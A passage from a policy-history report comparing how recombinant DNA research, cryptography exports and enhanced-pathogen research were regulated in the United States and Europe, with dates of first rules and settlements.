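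Other towns and states began to consider their own rules. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977, but neither chamber passed any of them. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an independent commission to regulate the research, while a House bill would have given the job to the health department.

This had several causes. Scientists at first accepted the idea of a federal law, partly because it might stop cities from writing stricter ones, but they lobbied hard against Kennedy's commission. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists in gut infections concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even if it carried foreign genes. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that autumn. Berg gave Grace a different explanation, that politicians lost interest in a ban once they saw the prospect of commercial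 products.

The NIH guidelines probably also made a statute harder to argue for. Its supporters had no accident to point to, and they were asking for a second set of controls on research that looked increasingly safe. Timing also helped the scientists. Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, dates the commercial phase of American biotechnology from 1980, so the guidelines came before most of the companies that might have fought them.

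### Looser limits from 1978

In December 1978 the NIH lowered the containment levels for many experiments and exempted others. Biologists had discovered in 1977 that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so a random piece of animal DNA was unlikely to make a working protein in *E. coli*. NIH researchers had also put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, given the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and found that the viral DNA in this form was much less infectious than the virus itself. The agency relaxed the guidelines further in 1980 and several times afterwards, and by 2015 they placed few limits on recombinant DNA research.

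Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, objects that officials dismantled the controls without "anything like adequate knowledge of the hazards" (quoted by Peterson). She has a point about the evidence available at the time, because the Falmouth conclusions concerned only epidemics from one strain, not the safety of laboratory workers or of other host organisms. But decades of routine use have since given little reason to think the decision was wrong. The government also added more members of the public to the NIH's advisory committee in 1978, so the revision was not left entirely to scientists.

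This sequence fits poorly with Rabitz's account of rules that harden in layers, because the substance of the rules weakened a great deal while their form survived. His theory concerns international rules, so one national case does not refute it.

### Subjects the organisers kept off the agenda

The organisers of Asilomar limited the meeting to the accidental hazards of laboratory work. They deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, although one working group still warned of military uses and recommended banning them by treaty. Magazines and bioethicists had been debating human genetic engineering for years, as *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes, so the organisers could not have overlooked it. Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser, thought the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions.

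The Soviet weapons programme soon exposed the first of these gaps, because laboratory containment rules could not stop a government that wanted a dangerous organism.

Commercial development began quickly. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in April 1976, and two years later its scientists and their partners had engineered bacteria to make human insulin. Asilomar's organisers had acknowledged in their statement that large-scale use in industry, medicine and farming might cause serious problems, but they put off dealing with them.

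The containment grades were of little use for the first proposals to release engineered bacteria outdoors. In 1983 the NIH approved a field test of bacteria meant to protect crops from frost. Opponents sued, and in 1984 a federal judge stopped the test because the agency had not properly considered its environmental effects. The field trials took place in California in 1987, with approval from the Environmental Protection Agency.

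Gene editing, which changes DNA at a chosen place, raised the ethical questions again. Berg helped organise a meeting in 2015 on editing human embryos, this time with ethicists and lawyers. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, count it among several attempts to improve on the Asilomar model. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of children whose DNA he had edited as embryos. Informal agreement among leading researchers, which had held in 1974, did not stop him.

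### American products and European processes

Western Europe and the United States at first treated laboratory research in similar ways. The European Commission proposed a binding law in 1978, but as fears subsided, governments adopted only a recommendation in 1982 that laboratories notify the authorities of their work. European and American policies later diverged on organisms that companies wanted to release or sell.

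In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which relied on existing laws and divided the work among existing agencies. The Food and Drug Administration would review foods and medicines, the Department of Agriculture plants that might act as pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides and many microbes. Officials reasoned that joining DNA was not dangerous in itself, so regulators should judge a product by what it was and how people would use it.

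The European Community adopted two directives in April 1990, one on work in containment and the other on deliberate release. They created a legal category, the genetically modified organism (GMO), defined as an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Anyone who wanted to release or sell a GMO needed official consent, which required a risk assessment.

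Suppose one breeder treats seeds with a chemical that causes mutations and finds a maize plant that survives a certain weedkiller, while another gets the same result by inserting a gene from a bacterium. Under the European rules, only the second breeder needed consent. American regulators were supposed to judge the maize itself, however it was made. In practice, the method still mattered, because the Department of Agriculture's 1987 rules mostly covered crops whose makers had used DNA from plant pests.

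Politics explains the difference better than the research decisions of the 1970s do, because scientists on both continents had read the same papers and taken part in the same conference. The Reagan administration wanted to help a new industry and avoid new statutes. In Europe, Denmark had passed a restrictive gene technology law in 1986, Green parties were campaigning against the technology in West Germany, and the Commission wanted one set of rules for the common market before national laws diverged. The early research decisions did shape the rules for laboratories on both continents, including the containment levels biologists still use.

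### Europe's 2026 law on new genomic techniques

Gene editing made the European category harder to defend. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GMO law covered organisms made with new mutation techniques but still exempted those made with older methods, such as irradiating seeds. A plant with one deliberate change to its DNA therefore needed full approval, while an irradiated plant with many unknown changes did not. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), who are sympathetic to gene editing, write in *UPDATE ON GENE EDITING IN AGRICULTURE IN THE EU* that developing a crop under the GMO rules often cost several tens of millions of euros, which effectively kept out all but large multinational companies.

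The EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388 on 17 June 2026. It covers plants made by targeted mutation or by adding genes from plants they could breed with, and sorts them into two categories, NGT-1 and NGT-2. An NGT-1 plant has only a limited number and type of changes, which conventional breeding could also have produced. Once the authorities verify this, most GMO requirements no longer apply. All other plants under the law are NGT-2 and still need a risk assessment and authorisation. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or to produce known insecticidal substances cannot be NGT-1, however small the change, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Sellers must label NGT-1 seed, and organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

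Under the EU's new law on genomic plants, the technique used to create a plant still determines whether the law applies, and the organic ban depends entirely on the technique. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* is therefore only partly right in reporting that the EU will now regulate plants by their final characteristics rather than the process that created them. Gene-edited farm animals and microorganisms stay under the old rules. The plants also stay under those rules for now because, according to the European Commission, the law took effect on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028.

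### Dates for laboratories and for products

The start date is October 1972, when Berg's group published its paper on a recombinant DNA molecule. The best alternative is November 1973, when Cohen, Boyer and their colleagues published a method for copying recombinant DNA in bacteria.

| Event | Date | Time from October 1972 | Time from November 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First binding rule, and settlement for American laboratories: NIH guidelines | June 1976 | 3 years 8 months | 2 years 7 months |
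| Settlement for American products: Coordinated Framework | June 1986 | 13 years 8 months | 12 years 7 months |
| Settlement in Europe: the two directives | April 1990 | 17 years 6 months | 16 years 5 months |

The NIH loosened the rules a great deal after 1976, but it did so by moving experiments to lower levels of containment. It kept the levels themselves, the grant conditions and the university committees, which is why this section dates the laboratory settlement to 1976. Someone who cares more about strictness than structure might prefer the early 1980s, when most of the loosening was over.

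For Europe, the strongest alternative date is 2003, when the EU centralised the approval of genetically modified food and animal feed under its new food safety authority. The 2026 law makes an exception to the GMO category but keeps the category, so it does not change when the rules settled.

### Foresight and self-interest

Grace, whose study of Szilard came up earlier, found that the scientists at Asilomar were responding to experiments they could already do, despite the conference's reputation for foresight. Baltimore told her that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away, and that he knew of nobody who had predicted how easy the new method would be. She found no sign of preparation for risks fifteen years ahead, which interested her because of its relevance to AI. MIRI, which published her study, notes that nobody had independently vetted its conclusions.

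The dangers turned out to be close to non-existent, so we cannot tell from this case whether the precautions would have worked. Grace suggests imagining that dangerous organisms escaped about once a month and that better procedures halved the rate. The procedures would halve the harm if the organisms caused a mild stomach illness, but would delay the disaster by about a month if one escaped organism could destroy civilisation. She also found that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have talked himself out of his worries if Berg's experiment had been his own.

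Critics see the meeting mainly as a way for scientists to keep control of their field. Blue and Hogan argue that it limited the discussion to technical matters, gave technical experts the leading role and left the public to receive their conclusions. Good evidence supports the claim about motive. Many participants wanted to avoid outside regulation, and on the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, frightened them by explaining who might sue if someone fell ill. The organisers also declined to publish a dissenting working group's view at length, and the historian Sheldon Krimsky thought they did this to hide disagreement. Cohen and Boyer, by contrast, complained that the atmosphere made people afraid to oppose restrictions.

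The scientists had stopped some of their own experiments and accepted expensive rules that proved stricter than necessary, so self-interest seems to have affected what the rules covered more than how strict they were. The molecular biologists at the meeting were unlikely to ask whether companies should own the method or who should decide about editing human genes, and those questions went unanswered.

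Some of the organisers doubted that anyone could repeat the exercise. At a reunion in 2000, Berg argued that it had worked because scientists raised the alarm themselves and finished before a permanent opposition formed. He thought that a similar effort in 2000 would have deadlocked over commercial interests and conflicting values.

### Organisms designed to leave the laboratory

In February 2025 about 300 people from six continents came to Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The organisers invited a wider range of people than in 1975 and included several topics left out of the first meeting, among them weapons. Groups of participants wrote statements, which the organisers would publish only if at least 30 people signed them (Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

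One of the five themes was organisms meant for release, such as modified crops or microbes that clean up pollution. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, written by one of the theme's two organisers, argues that the 1975 meeting encouraged people to equate safety with physical containment, and that this no longer necessarily works for such organisms. A microbe meant to break down oil in soil is useless if it dies on leaving the laboratory, as the EK2 strains were supposed to do. Designers can make an organism depend on a nutrient that people supply, or give it genes that kill it after a set time, but mutations can disable these safeguards in a large population. Regulators also need to know how far the organism will spread, whether it will pass its genes to other organisms, and whether anyone could remove it. Regulators did not have to answer those questions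 under the 1976 guidelines, which forbade release.

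## Public cryptography and the end of United States export limits

While biologists argued over recombinant DNA, American mathematicians and engineers began publishing research on codes, a subject the government had mostly kept secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, wanted to limit what they published. It could not attach conditions to grants as the NIH had, because another agency paid for much of the academic work. Officials had more success with export law, which they used until 2000 to limit the strength of the encryption that companies sold.

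Encryption uses a key, usually a long number, to turn a message into unreadable text. Until the 1970s, the sender and receiver needed the same secret key, so they had to meet or trust a courier. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid this, called public-key cryptography. Each person has two linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The method relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant but may take impractically long to recover them from the result. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT built a complete system, RSA, based on the difficulty of recovering the primes.

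After the Second World War nearly all the customers for encryption were governments and armed forces, so American officials classed it as a munition. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, the NSA feared that open research might lead foreign governments to adopt codes the agency could not break, discover that their existing codes were weak, or learn how to attack American ones. Some American equipment in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the war, and the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030, so one published discovery could make equipment obsolete long before the government expected to replace it. Wallerstein also saw a risk in secrecy, because American businesses increasingly needed good encryption to protect themselves from fraud and sabotage.

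### The 1977 letter and the secrecy orders

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) about a symposium where Hellman's group was to present its work. He warned that the speakers and the institute might be breaking arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the NSA. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, attributes the warning to the agency itself. However, the NSA's director denied that the agency was behind the letter, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

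In SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, Hellman recalls thinking the penalty was about five years in jail. Stanford's lawyer told him that applying the law to research would be unconstitutional, but that only a court could settle the matter. The symposium went ahead. Professors presented some of their students' papers to make sure the universities would defend them, and the government took no action.

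Officials also tried to use patent law to restrict cryptography. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist there, had invented. Six months later the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face up to two years in prison. The order did not say why the device had to be secret or for how long. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap device that scrambled telephone calls. After protests, officials withdrew both orders in 1978.

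The NSA had a little more influence through research funding. In 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in the United States, agreed to show cryptography proposals to the NSA but said it would disregard any objection given without reasons. In 1980 the NSA offered to take over funding cryptography research, including a proposal from Adleman. The White House decided that both agencies would continue to fund such research. The NSF's grant to Adleman required him to submit any results that might need classification to the NSF and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest and negotiated different wording.

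Diffie and Landau (2000) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that officials wanted the kind of control over cryptography that they claimed over atomic energy through the restricted data category, but failed dramatically. Diffie is hardly neutral, and he and Landau both worked for a computer company that wanted looser rules, but the NSA's willingness to settle for a voluntary arrangement supports their account.

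### Voluntary review of papers from 1980

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group at the NSA's request. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. They considered making authors submit every paper on cryptography to the agency but decided against it, partly because they had no access to secret information and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary.

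Under the system they recommended instead, the NSA invited authors to send it papers when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would return them promptly with any changes it wanted and, as far as possible, its reasons. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals were free to ignore the process. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared it would lead to compulsory review.

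By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It raised concerns about two of them and, according to Wallerstein, resolved both to everyone's satisfaction. The few dozen researchers in the field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so they were submitting a fair share of their work. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) gives no later total, but reports that the review system was still running, that the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and that academic research had apparently suffered no lasting harm.

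This was an easy way to avoid a fight, but there is little evidence about whether cryptographers would have held back a major discovery. The NSA worried that a journal might print a "blockbuster" paper before the agency's reviewers could react. Diffie and Hellman had published such a paper four years before the system began. Physicists stopped publishing in 1940 because they feared a German bomb, but many cryptographers thought the public needed their results.

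### Forty-bit keys and the American market

Officials could still control product exports. Each sale of an item on the State Department's munitions list needed a licence that named the product and the customer, but companies that sold through dealers often did not know who the customer would be. Approval could take weeks or months. The department, which took advice from the NSA, could refuse a licence even if the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere. The Commerce Department had a separate list for dual-use goods, with lighter rules that took foreign competition into account.

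In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on faster export approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits (binary digits). A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month, and each extra bit doubles the time needed. A 56-bit key, the length used in the government's 1977 Data Encryption Standard (DES), would have taken the same computer more than 5,000 years, though an intelligence agency with many fast machines would have needed far less time.

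A message encrypted with a 40-bit key was easy to break, but the NSA could not have been happy with widespread use of even weak encryption. Its interception equipment had to select which messages to record within a fraction of a second, which was difficult when they were encrypted.

Cryptographers already used key length as a rough measure of strength, and officials made it a legal category. Officials could have divided products by type of customer instead, as they did in 2000. Key length was a poor way to separate military from civilian goods, because a code strong enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also strong enough for a top-secret message.

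The export limits also weakened encryption inside the United States, although no law restricted its use there. Computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad. A second, stronger version for Americans would have cost money and might not have worked smoothly with the foreign version, and foreign customers would have known they were getting something worse. Many companies therefore sold the weak version everywhere.

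Publication in 1976 did not immediately end government control. Anyone could read how the method worked, but most people got their software from a few large companies, which needed export licences. Vermeer thinks the policy very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although determined users, who probably worried the NSA most, could still get it.

### The failure of the Clipper chip

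In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that used DES. Officials feared that a mass market for such telephones would defeat police wiretaps. In April 1993 the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA algorithm and an 80-bit key. The government would split a copy of each chip's key between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both parts. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, users would have had much stronger protection than DES offered against everyone except the American government.

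Almost all the public comments opposed the Clipper chip standard. The government adopted it anyway in February 1994, as a voluntary standard, and AT&T put the chip in its telephone, but few others wanted it. Customers could buy or copy encryption to which the government held no key, so they had little reason to choose the chip, especially if they were foreign. The government had more success with the telephone network, where Congress passed a law in 1994 requiring telephone companies to build in the means for wiretapping.

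### Copied software, court cases and online commerce

Export limits were harder to enforce on software than on machines. In the early 1990s the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated him for more than a year, and the case ended without explanation. MIT Press had meanwhile published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government did not challenge the book. Open-source software, whose authors share the code freely, made control harder still, because foreign programmers could add strong encryption to an American program exported without it.

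Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued the government after the State Department told him he needed a licence to export his encryption program, a paper describing it, and a set of instructions in English. In May 1999 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled in his favour by two judges to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority held that source code is a form of expression, and that the rules required people to get permission before they spoke while giving officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse. The rules also, oddly, exempted a printed book of code but required a licence for the same code on a floppy disk.

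The court soon withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could hear the case, but that hearing never took place because the government changed the rules. In April 2000, after the change, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. The courts therefore did not end the export limits, though the government had reason to fear that the Supreme Court would strike them down.

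Meanwhile, companies were pressing the government. Shops and banks needed encryption to do business online, and computer makers in Europe and Asia were ready to supply it. In 1996 a National Research Council panel of sixteen experts concluded that the advantages of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Critics of the export limits had expected the panel to side with the government, since many members were former officials and thirteen had received security clearances. The panel's conclusion therefore countered the argument that only people with access to secrets could judge the policy.

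Commerce seems to have been the most important of these causes. PGP had circulated for years before officials relaxed the export limits, and the court cases were still unfinished when they did. Diffie and Landau also rank the internet first, though they add that the American military wanted cheap commercial products with good security and could not expect companies to make them while exports were so restricted.

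The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, predicted in a report around 1981 that powerful encryption would cost almost nothing to build into equipment within five to ten years, and that civilian and security needs would increasingly conflict. In Collingridge's terms, the government had the knowledge early, but it kept a policy that worked tolerably well for its intelligence agencies until the cost to industry became too great.

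### From the 1996 transfer to the 2000 rules

In November 1996, Clinton (1996), in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*, set conditions for moving encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. Products designed for military use stayed on the munitions list, according to a memorandum from the White House (1996). The Bureau of Export Administration carried out the move on 30 December through *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996).

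The transfer changed less than it might appear. Clinton's order declared that encryption exports could harm national security even if foreign companies sold comparable products, so officials did not have to consider foreign competition, although they had to for other dual-use goods. The order also gave the Justice Department a vote on licensing. The State Department staff who had handled encryption moved to Commerce.

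The government still hoped for access to keys, so for two years from the start of 1997 it let companies export DES products fairly freely if they promised to develop systems that would let investigators recover a user's key. In September 1998 it dropped that condition for keys of up to 56 bits, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys. Later that year American negotiators persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, to exempt from controls only mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. But each member could still decide for itself, and European governments became less willing to follow the American lead after reports that the United States was intercepting commercial communications.

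By the summer of 1999 a bill to loosen the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives. In September Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself, which left the details to the administration rather than Congress. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), in force from 14 January 2000, let companies sell encryption of any key length to private customers abroad after a technical review, normally of no more than 30 days. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments. People who published open-source code only had to tell the government where it was. Companies still needed a licence to sell other products to foreign governments, and restrictions on seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained.

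Diffie and Landau call this a clever compromise. Individuals and small companies abroad could now buy strong encryption fairly freely, while officials kept more control over equipment for national communication networks, the main target of American interception. In July 2000, after the European Union removed most of its own controls, the United States dropped its licence requirement for exports to EU members and several other countries.

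### Weak keys that outlasted the rules

The 40-bit era left a technical problem in the standards for secure connections. Two computers setting up such a connection must first agree on a method both can use. Engineers in the 1990s wrote weak "export-grade" options into the shared standards so that American products could connect with the versions sold abroad. After 2000 nobody had a legal reason to use those options, but many systems kept supporting them because removing an old option can break connections with old equipment.

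In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could still exploit this leftover support for export-grade encryption in some cases, even when both computers could use strong keys. Vermeer also links export-grade encryption to weaknesses, made public in 2023, in TETRA, a radio standard that public safety organisations use in many countries.

Technical standards can cause lock-in even without power stations or factories. Engineers had already built the rule into standards by the time the government abandoned it, and no single authority could remove it from every computer. Supporters of the limits in the 1990s could weigh the harm to American sales against the benefit to intelligence, but few people considered the work of cleaning up afterwards.

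### A settlement date for exports only

The start date is November 1976, when Diffie and Hellman published their method. Mathematicians at Britain's signals intelligence agency had found the main ideas a few years earlier, but the agency kept them secret until 1997. Starting with RSA instead would shorten the intervals by about a year.

| Event | Date | Time from November 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| First binding rule: encryption on the munitions list | Before 1976 | Already in force |
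| Transfer to the Commerce Department | December 1996 | 20 years |
| Settlement of export rules | January 2000 | 23 years |

The first binding rule was older than the technology, as with the 1899 ban on gas shells. Officials put public-key cryptography in a category they had created for military code machines, and much of the later conflict was over whether it belonged there.

Under the definition used here, the export rules cannot have settled before 2000, when the type of product and customer replaced key length as the main test. The best alternative date is 1996, when encryption for civilian use was no longer classed as a munition. Later changes have kept the 2000 framework. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls*, for example, amended the main licence exception and the conditions for mass-market products.

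The settlement also survived the attacks of 11 September 2001. Weeks later, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he soon gave up.

Whether governments can require access to encrypted messages, the question behind the Clipper chip, was still unsettled after 2000. Since then American officials have tried to insert hidden weaknesses into encryption standards, according to Vermeer, and have fought with companies over end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company that carries a message from reading it. Disputes over lawful access continued into 2025 and 2026, both in the United States and elsewhere. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new British users its strongest protection for data stored online, after press reports that the British government had demanded access. A law requiring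 such access would change what companies may sell at home, even if the export rules stayed the same. Anyone who considers access the central issue could reasonably say that the rules for encryption have not settled.

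## Research on enhanced pathogens and mirror life

Some biologists deliberately change microbes in ways that may make them spread more easily, cause worse disease or resist treatment. People usually call this gain-of-function research, although the term also covers much harmless biology. The dispute is over work that could produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. Supporters want to learn which changes in a natural virus should worry health officials, and to test vaccines and drugs against strains that may appear later. Critics think that the experiments have little predictive value and that an accident or theft could start an outbreak.

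American rules for research on enhanced pathogens have not settled. The government has rewritten them five times since 2012, and in late 2026 laboratories were still waiting for instructions on the latest version. Mirror life, which does not yet exist, is a useful comparison because scientists called for a halt before anyone could make it.

### Two influenza papers in 2011

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread from person to person. The NIH had funded both projects, and both teams had sent papers to journals before the public argument began.

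That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work, but it could not force the journals to comply. Ten days later Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH's infectious disease institute, and two colleagues defended the research in the *Washington Post*. In *The Fauci factor*, the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who campaigns against such research, complains that after this no virologist could express an opinion, and that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments. The first complaint is overstated, since more than 200 scientists signed a statement of concern in 2014. The second is fair, because the government commissioned a formal assessment only after the controversy.

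In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day moratorium, which they extended to about a year. Unlike the biologists who paused before Asilomar, they already had their main results. The advisory board changed its mind in March after seeing revised versions of the two papers, and both came out in full that spring and summer. The Dutch government had made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could publish, much as American officials had tried to use export law against cryptographers.

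In March 2012, the White House told agencies to check the research they funded for work that others could easily misuse. The policy covered 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of outcome, such as making an agent more harmful or easier to transmit. An agency could demand precautions or withdraw its funding.

### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

Laboratory accidents prompted the next change. In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and it admitted that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. These incidents weakened the argument that good laboratories do not make such mistakes, although none of them involved gain-of-function research.

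In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted three years, during which consultants compared risks with benefits and the advisory board drafted recommendations.

In January 2017 the White House issued guidance on what should replace the pause. In December the health department adopted a framework based on that guidance, and the NIH lifted the pause. The framework required a committee to review any proposal likely to create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", meaning one that researchers had made more dangerous and that could spread widely and cause serious illness in people. The committee examined only a handful of projects in its first five years. Critics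 suspected that officials read the definition narrowly, though perhaps few scientists proposed such work.

### The 2024 policy and the 2025 executive order

Covid-19 turned a debate among specialists into a partisan dispute. At Senate hearings in 2021, Rand Paul, a Republican senator, accused Fauci of having funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the pandemic began. Fauci replied that the work did not meet the definition. In 2023 the advisory board concluded that the definition was too narrow.

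In May 2024, the White House published a wider policy that, in NIH's words, "merges, revises, and supersedes" the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017. According to COGR, an association of research universities, it vastly expanded the range of agents and types of experiment that needed review. Institutions had until 6 May 2025 to prepare.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump, whose administration blamed the pandemic on a laboratory leak, signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a new policy. Two days later, in its *Implementation Update*, NIH refused new applications for such research and withdrew its instructions for the 2024 policy. NIH had applied that policy for about a day, after universities had spent a year preparing for it.

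In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) ordered grantees to search their projects for covered research. According to the University of Maine's summary for its staff, the NIH would end support for projects by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest.

### The funding ban of July 2026

The 2025 order gave officials 120 days to write the new policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. That set the deadline in early September 2025, but they took until 20 July 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 policy, along with the oversight described in its three predecessors. The official reason is that one clear standard should replace several complex and subjective ones, according to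 ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the health department's preparedness office.

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes the policy as the first explicit prohibition. Earlier policies mostly required review or temporarily paused funding. Under the new policy, no agency may fund research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes. Research with only a potential for such an outcome may go ahead if a new independent body reviews it and the researchers change the experiment to keep it outside the ban.

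Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall under either heading, and the reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A laboratory that discovers it may have done banned work must stop that work at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for new federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

As of late July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects paused until the agency set its own requirements. One passage of the policy gives funding agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline was either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers, still classed the policy as a future change and recorded no guidance from the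 NIH.

| Step | Who had to comply | Effect on earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' moratorium, January 2012 | The signatories, by choice | None |
| Review policy, March 2012 | Agencies funding work on 15 agents and, through them, grantees | First binding rule |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | Applicants for federal money to work on three kinds of virus | Added to the 2012 policy |
| Review framework, 2017 | Applicants to the health department | Replaced the pause |
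| Wider policy, May 2024 | Federally funded researchers and institutions | Replaced the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017 |
| Executive order, May 2025 | Federally funded researchers, including those abroad | Displaced the 2024 policy |
| Funding ban, July 2026 | Institutions that receive federal life sciences money | Replaced the 2024 policy |

The table leaves out a companion policy of September 2014, which made universities set up their own reviews of the 15 agents.

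### Grant conditions and the work they miss

As with recombinant DNA, federal agencies pay for much of this research, so the White House could make each new rule a condition of grants. Officials acknowledge in a footnote to the 2026 policy that stopping all such work by American organisations would require another law. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reports that Paul has repeatedly introduced bills to create an independent agency to review risky projects, but even this agency would review only proposals for federal funding.

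A company that takes no federal money can therefore ignore the ban, although officials "strongly encourage" it to adopt similar controls and warn that refusal may count against it in later applications. A university with any federal life sciences grant must look for such research in every laboratory and report privately funded cases each year. A separate law, the select agent programme, applies to anyone in the country who holds listed pathogens, whoever funds the work, but a newly altered microbe may not be on the list.

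Research abroad is even harder for the United States to control. It can refuse to fund a laboratory in another country but cannot stop that country's government from paying for the same experiment. The Biological Weapons Convention permits such research if it has a peaceful purpose.

These rules keep changing partly because grant conditions are as easy to replace as they are to adopt. But the NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976 were also grant conditions, and they have lasted half a century. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards, though it would keep the university committees. The main difference seems to be that fears about recombinant DNA soon faded, whereas fifteen years of argument and a pandemic of disputed origin have deepened disagreement over enhanced pathogens.

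### Why the definition keeps changing

The seven outcomes in the 2026 ban are close to the seven in the 2012 policy. Most of them come from a 2004 report by a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, as Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. Scientists thus defined a category that has lasted through every revision of the rules, while officials have kept changing which microbes the outcomes apply to, how likely an outcome must be, and what happens when a project qualifies.

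Lists of microbes are easy to follow but leave out anything new, as chemical weapons negotiators found with the Novichok agents. The 2026 policy instead uses a "risk-based approach", which covers any biological agent but relies much more on judgement. Suppose a company wants to know whether a virus could become resistant to its new drug. This is an ordinary question in developing medicines, but resistance to treatment is also one of the seven outcomes. The ban depends on whether there is a "substantial risk" of that outcome and whether it "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Two careful reviewers might disagree, and they would have to decide before anyone had done the experiment.

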